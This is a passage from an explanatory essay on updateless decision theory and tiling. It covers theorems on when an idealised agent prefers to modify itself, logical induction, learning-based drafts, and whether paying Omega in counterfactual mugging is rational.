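The proof holds for any prior and utility function. But as Demski and colleagues admit, it involves very little trust, because UDT 1.1 settles every choice in one calculation and leaves no later decisions. A realistic agent has to do new thinking in new situations, and can't predict its conclusions in detail. UDT 1.0 is closer to this, since it chooses one action while still uncertain about the others.

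However, an agent using UDT 1.0 can want to modify itself. If it expects to press red on both turns, it would gain by rewiring itself to press green on both. A theorem that UDT 1.0 agents have no wish to modify themselves therefore has to exclude problems like this.

**Policy coordination** means that if a policy π is at least as good overall as the agent's actual policy, then each action in π, judged by itself, is at least as good as the action the agent actually takes after the same observation. In symbols, if E(u | π\* = π) is at least the expected utility of the actual policy, then for every observation o, E(u | π\*(o) = π(o)) is at least the expected utility of the agent's actual action after o.

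The buttons example violates this assumption when q is 0.9. Pressing green twice is the better policy, even though a single press of red is worth $4.50 and a single press of green is worth $1.

**Theorem 2.** If policy fairness and policy coordination both hold, UDT 1.0 never finds a self-modifying action strictly better than all the others.

1. Suppose that after some observation o, a self-modifying action is better than every action that isn't self-modifying. UDT 1.0 takes the best action available, so its actual action after o is a self-modifying one.
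2. By policy fairness, the effective version of its actual policy is just as good as the actual policy.
3. By policy coordination, the effective version's action after o is therefore at least as good as the actual action.
4. But the effective version's action isn't self-modifying, which contradicts the supposition.

Demski and colleagues acknowledge a weakness here. The agent trusts itself because of what they call a "bold and unjustifiable assumption" that its own decisions are good, not because of anything in the way it decides.

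### Faith in a choice the agent has not made

Their third theorem tries to derive trust from the agent's knowledge of its own decision rule. It covers a self-modifying action m that the agent could take now, after observation o, and that would fix its response to another observation, o′. Let m̂ be the imitation of m, and call an action "ordinary" if it isn't self-modifying. Let w(a, b) be the expected utility of taking a after o and b after o′, and let "argmax" stand for the option that gives the highest value. The agent can describe its action after o′ without knowing what it is, and the proof uses two such descriptions:

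- **J:** "After o′, I take the action that belongs to the best pair", or π\*(o′) = argmax over b of [the maximum over ordinary a of w(a, b)].
- **K:** "After o′, I take the action that UDT 1.0 recommends", or π\*(o′) = argmax over b of E(u | π\*(o′) = b).

Theorem 3 has five assumptions, given here in the form in which the proof uses them:

| Assumption | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Limited self-modification | m fixes one response, to a different observation, and can't force a further self-modification | m sets π\*(o′) = b, with o′ ≠ o and b ordinary |
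| Fine-grained fairness | m is worth the same as its imitation together with the response it would have fixed | E(u given m) = w(m̂, b) |
| Faith in joint argmax | relying on J is worth at least as much as the best pair | max over a of E(u given a and J) ≥ max over a and b of w(a, b) |
| Action coordination | the agent is certain that J and K describe the same action | p(the actions in J and K are the same) = 1 |
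| Knowledge of decision procedure | the agent is certain that it will follow UDT 1.0 | p(K) = 1 |

**Theorem 3.** Under these five assumptions, UDT 1.0 does not strictly prefer any self-modifying action.

The proof is a chain of comparisons:

1. By fine-grained fairness, m is worth w(m̂, b).
2. This is no more than the value of the best pair, since m̂ and b are themselves a pair.
3. By faith in joint argmax, the best pair is worth no more than the best ordinary action combined with J.
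4. By action coordination, J can give way to K without changing the value.
5. Because the agent is already certain of K, mentioning K adds nothing. What remains is the value of the best ordinary action, so m is no better than that.

This is an improvement on Theorem 2, because the agent can trust its later choice without knowing what the choice will be. But the third step relies on something close to the conclusion. Suppose a robot can charge its battery or clean in the morning, and deliver a parcel or stay in during the evening:

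| | Deliver | Stay in |
|---|---|---|
| Charge | 10 | 2 |
| Clean | 4 | 3 |

The robot could also charge its battery while rewiring itself to deliver the parcel, which by fine-grained fairness is worth 10. If it sees only an 80% chance that its evening calculation will pick delivery, then charging without rewiring is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 2 = 8.4, so it prefers to rewire itself. Faith in joint argmax excludes this case by requiring the robot to value its unknown evening choice at 10 or more.

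Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is. The theorem leaves out an agent that doubts its own future reasoning, which is the kind one would like to understand. They also note that the agent has to form expectations about its own expectations, which would need something like the self-describing probability function of Christiano and his co-authors.

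The restrictions on self-modification are severe too. An edit can only replace an entry in the policy, so the theorems don't cover an agent that builds a successor because the successor can work out more than it can, which is the case that produced the Löbian obstacle. Demski and colleagues expect that the assumption of limited self-modification can be relaxed a good deal, but not completely. An agent that learns from experience can't find out how good a permanent change is, because it will never have seen all the consequences.

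Demski's later paper, *Communication & Trust* (2025), relaxes another restriction. According to Demski's *Understanding Trust project update* (2026), the earlier paper treated self-modifying actions as a separate class with known and certain effects, while the later one allows any action to have some chance of disrupting the agent's computation. Demski calls the improvement incremental. In writing notes from 2025, Demski traces the idea for the paper to a conference where Scott Garrabrant suggested letting different instances of an updateless agent communicate.

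### Indifference to being replaced

All three theorems conclude that the agent has no strict preference for modifying itself, but it may still be indifferent. Policy fairness makes such indifference common. An updateless agent facing Omega could rewire itself to hand over $10 whenever Omega asks, without any calculation. If it would have paid anyway, the edit doesn't change its effective policy, so it is exactly as good as leaving itself alone. The agent could keep making such edits, one response at a time, until a fixed table of responses had replaced its decision theory.

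The theorems therefore establish reflective consistency but not reflective stability, which would require the agent to reject every successor that works differently. The difference has no effect within the model, since the table produces the same behavior as the agent it replaces, but it could matter a great deal in practice. A table is reliable only for the observations that its designer foresaw, and an agent with a slightly wrong model of the world might regard a harmful edit as harmless. One could add a rule that the agent breaks ties in favor of staying as it is, but the agent would have no motive to keep that rule either.

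### Logical induction

All of this assumes that the agent can calculate any expectation it needs. The leading theory of agents that can't is *logical induction*, which Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen, Critch, Soares and Taylor published in 2016. As *Math for AI safety* explains, a logical inductor treats mathematical sentences as stocks. Each day it sets a price between 0 and 1 for some of them, while a slow deductive process reveals which ones are theorems. The prices act as probabilities, and they must be good enough that no polynomial-time trader who risks a limited amount can make unlimited profits.

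Suppose nine out of ten sentences of some easily recognized kind turn out to be true, but the inductor keeps pricing them at 0.5. A simple trader could buy them every day and grow rich, so the inductor has to learn to price them at about 0.9, even if it can't yet prove any of them.

Bayesians often defend the laws of probability with *Dutch books*, sets of bets that an incoherent person would accept but that guarantee a loss. Demski and colleagues point out that this argument is fair only if the bookmaker knows no more than the person betting. For an agent with limited computing power, it isn't clear what "knows" means, because some consequences of its beliefs are easy to find and others are impossible to find in practice. Logical induction replaces this older standard and requires only that an agent not be *easy* to exploit.

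A logical inductor comes to trust its later beliefs. In the long run, its current estimate of a quantity agrees with what it expects its later estimate to be. If it priced a sentence at 0.5 while expecting a price of 0.7 next week, a trader could profit by buying now and selling then. This trust doesn't depend on a proof that the later beliefs are sound, so Löb's theorem doesn't prevent it.

Trusting one's later beliefs is easier than trusting one's later actions, though. Sam Eisenstat proved a limited tiling result for an agent that bases its decisions on a logical inductor. The agent repeatedly chooses between two actions, and it learns not to prefer handing over its next few choices to some other algorithm. The proof has several limits:

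- **Simple rivals.** The other algorithm must be simple enough for the agent to work out its choices in advance. The result doesn't cover an algorithm that depends on the inductor's own future prices, as a serious rival might.
- **Causal reasoning.** Utility is a known function of the agent's actions, so the agent can recalculate what it would have earned by acting differently. In Newcomb's problem it would find that taking both boxes always pays more, and would learn to take both.
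- **A fixed number of steps.** Trust over ten steps builds on trust over nine, and the small errors at each step have to vanish together. This can fail when the number of steps keeps growing. A swimmer may be sure that anyone who kept swimming would reach a distant island, and still stay ashore because she isn't sure that she would keep swimming.
- **No hostile predictors.** The agent must expect as much from "whatever I do" as from the particular action it will choose. If the environment predicts its action and penalizes it, as Death does in Damascus, each action may look as if it has an even chance of success while "whatever I do" is certain to fail.

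The agent also gets no feedback about actions it never takes, and rewriting its own code is usually one of those.

### What should an updateless reasoner forget?

An updateless agent evaluates its actions by its earliest beliefs. This is a further problem for a logical inductor, whose earliest beliefs can be almost anything because it hasn't had time to think. Demski and colleagues want the agent to use what it learns later whenever that does no harm, and they illustrate this with another version of counterfactual mugging.

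Omega's coin is now biased, and every degree of bias is equally likely beforehand. The agent watches some practice tosses before the real one. If h is the probability of heads, paying is worth 100(1 − h) − 10h, which is positive when h is below 10/11. The right policy depends on what Omega considers when the coin lands tails:

- If Omega asks what the agent would have done after seeing *these* practice tosses, the agent should use them to estimate h. Nine heads in nine tosses make h exactly 10/11, so paying and refusing are equally good. After a tenth, h is 11/12 and the agent should refuse.
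- If Omega averages over all the practice tosses the agent might have seen, the agent should ignore them and pay, since the coin is fair on average.

UDT 1.1 therefore learns from the practice tosses exactly when Omega's reasoning takes them into account. More generally, it behaves as if it had updated whenever its choice after one observation has a negligible effect on how likely the other observations are and on how well things go after them. Demski and colleagues want the same behavior from an agent that learns by thinking. For such an agent, an "observation" would have to be its entire state of belief, and a sentence listing all its current probabilities is far longer than any sentence to which it has yet assigned a probability. Eisenstat has proposed extra coherence rules for these long sentences, but a tiling theorem for such agents is still a conjecture.

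### Errors that vanish on average

*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, an undated draft on a personal website, tries to do without perfect calculation. The draft has no byline, but the site belongs to Ed, a doctoral student in mathematics who lists a paper on "cyclic ablation". The author is therefore probably Eduard Kapelko, who wrote *Cyclic Ablation* (2025).

The draft first assumes the agent undervalues its later choice by at most ε. In the robot example, ε is 10 − 8.4 = 1.6. The chain of comparisons in Theorem 3 still works, with ε added at the third step. No later step magnifies the error, so self-modification can look better by at most ε.

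To shrink ε, the draft has the agent face the same problem repeatedly. It uses a theory of learning that Caspar Oesterheld, Demski and Vincent Conitzer published in 2023, in which hypotheses recommend actions and predict their rewards. One hypothesis might predict that the robot will get 9.9 for charging and delivering. The robot tests it, finds the prediction reliable, and can't keep accepting less. The draft proves that the average error over all rounds tends to zero, and extends this result to errors about which action is best and about the agent's own decision rule.

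An agent's average error can tend to zero even if it never stops making errors. If the agent made an error of 1 in rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, it would have made 100 errors by round 10,000, and the average would be 0.01. It might still want to modify itself in each of those rounds, and one such round is enough for it to make an edit that it can't reverse.

The result also needs the problem to have a certain structure. The agent's beliefs about its evening action must not depend on which morning action it takes, and the same morning action must be best whatever it does in the evening. The draft offers two ways to relax this:

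- **A condition that the agent can check for itself.** Its actual morning action must be best whatever it does in the evening, but its beliefs about the two actions may be linked. The robot's problem fails this test, because cleaning is better than charging if it is going to stay in. Where the condition holds, the agent has no lasting wish to modify itself, but it may miss the best policy overall.
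- **A commitment to explore.** The agent tries every pair of actions infinitely often, but more and more rarely. It then learns the value of each pair directly, and the draft needs no assumption about how the values in the table relate to one another. This is no use to an agent that faces the problem only once.

The learning agent in the draft chooses its morning and evening actions together, from a single table of estimates. It is therefore much more like UDT 1.1, which doesn't have to trust a later choice, than like UDT 1.0. The draft replaces perfect calculation with learning, but it avoids some of the difficulty that made Theorem 3 interesting. It still assumes limited self-modification and fine-grained fairness, and it doesn't settle what happens if the successor has its own logical inductor, with prices that may differ from its predecessor's.

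### Is it rational to pay Omega?

The obvious objection to updateless agents is that they knowingly accept losses, and the theorems don't resolve it. When the agent hands over $10, it has already seen the coin land heads. It knows that it will never receive the $100 and that its payment helps only a version of itself that doesn't exist.

The objection is stronger if Omega uses mathematics instead of a coin. Suppose Omega asks for $10 if the millionth digit of π is odd, and otherwise pays $100 to agents that would have paid had the digit been odd. An agent whose prior gives odd and even equal chances values paying at $45. If it then works out that the digit is odd, it still pays, for the sake of a case it now knows is impossible. An agent whose prior included the digit would refuse. Both agents now know the same facts, and they act differently only because of what they believed at the start.

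Causal and evidential decision theory need only the agent's present beliefs, so they don't have this problem. LessWrong's *Open-Minded Updatelessness* grants that UDT "in some senses, does not learn" and describes a compromise in which the agent changes some of the probabilities it uses to evaluate actions without fully updating on the evidence.

One way to reconcile UDT with the other theories is to separate acts from dispositions, as defenders of causal decision theory do in Newcomb's problem. UDT then evaluates policies, while the other theories evaluate acts. Demski rejected this compromise in 2026, arguing that we should test a decision rule as an engineer tests a design, by putting it into a problem and seeing how well it performs.

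For such a test to be fair, the agent's beliefs must match what happens when an agent with that rule faces the problem. Demski thinks the smoking lesion problem fails this condition for causal decision theorists. They know their decision theory is why they smoke, so they can't also believe the usual link between smoking and the gene applies to them. Counterfactual mugging meets the condition, because Omega can toss its coin for any kind of agent. Agents that pay get $45 on average, and agents that refuse get nothing.

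This argument depends on how strictly we interpret the condition. Demski also considers a version in which Omega can't deceive even the agents it imagines. An agent that sees heads must then allow that the coin may have landed tails and that it may exist only in Omega's imagination. If it thinks these two cases, being real after heads and being imagined after tails, are equally likely, and it cares about the money its real self gets, paying is worth $45 even though it has updated on everything it saw. On this reading, counterfactual mugging gives no reason to prefer UDT.

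Someone who is sure that she is real and has seen heads may also ask why she should care about an average. Demski answers that an agent is a collection of decisions with a shared purpose, and good advice shouldn't set them against one another. The agent on heads saves $10 by refusing, but this costs the agent on tails $100. I think this answer begs the question against anyone who denies that the two share a purpose, a position Demski allows for. An agent may care only about the world it is actually in, so that the coin helps determine what it cares about. Such an agent can refuse to pay without conflicting with itself.

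Demski considers UDT's dependence on a prior a real drawback, and sees deciding what the prior should contain, including which mathematical truths, as one of the main problems for UDT's supporters. Tiling can't settle this, because the proof of Theorem 1 works for every prior. An agent with absurd initial beliefs has no more wish to modify itself than one with sensible beliefs.

Demski's research has moved towards agents that do update. According to *Abram Demski*, a profile from the research mentoring program MATS, he now gives less priority to perfecting decision theory and works on a model with two logical inductors, one representing the progress of human science and philosophy and the other the progress of AI. He asks when one of them should trust the other.
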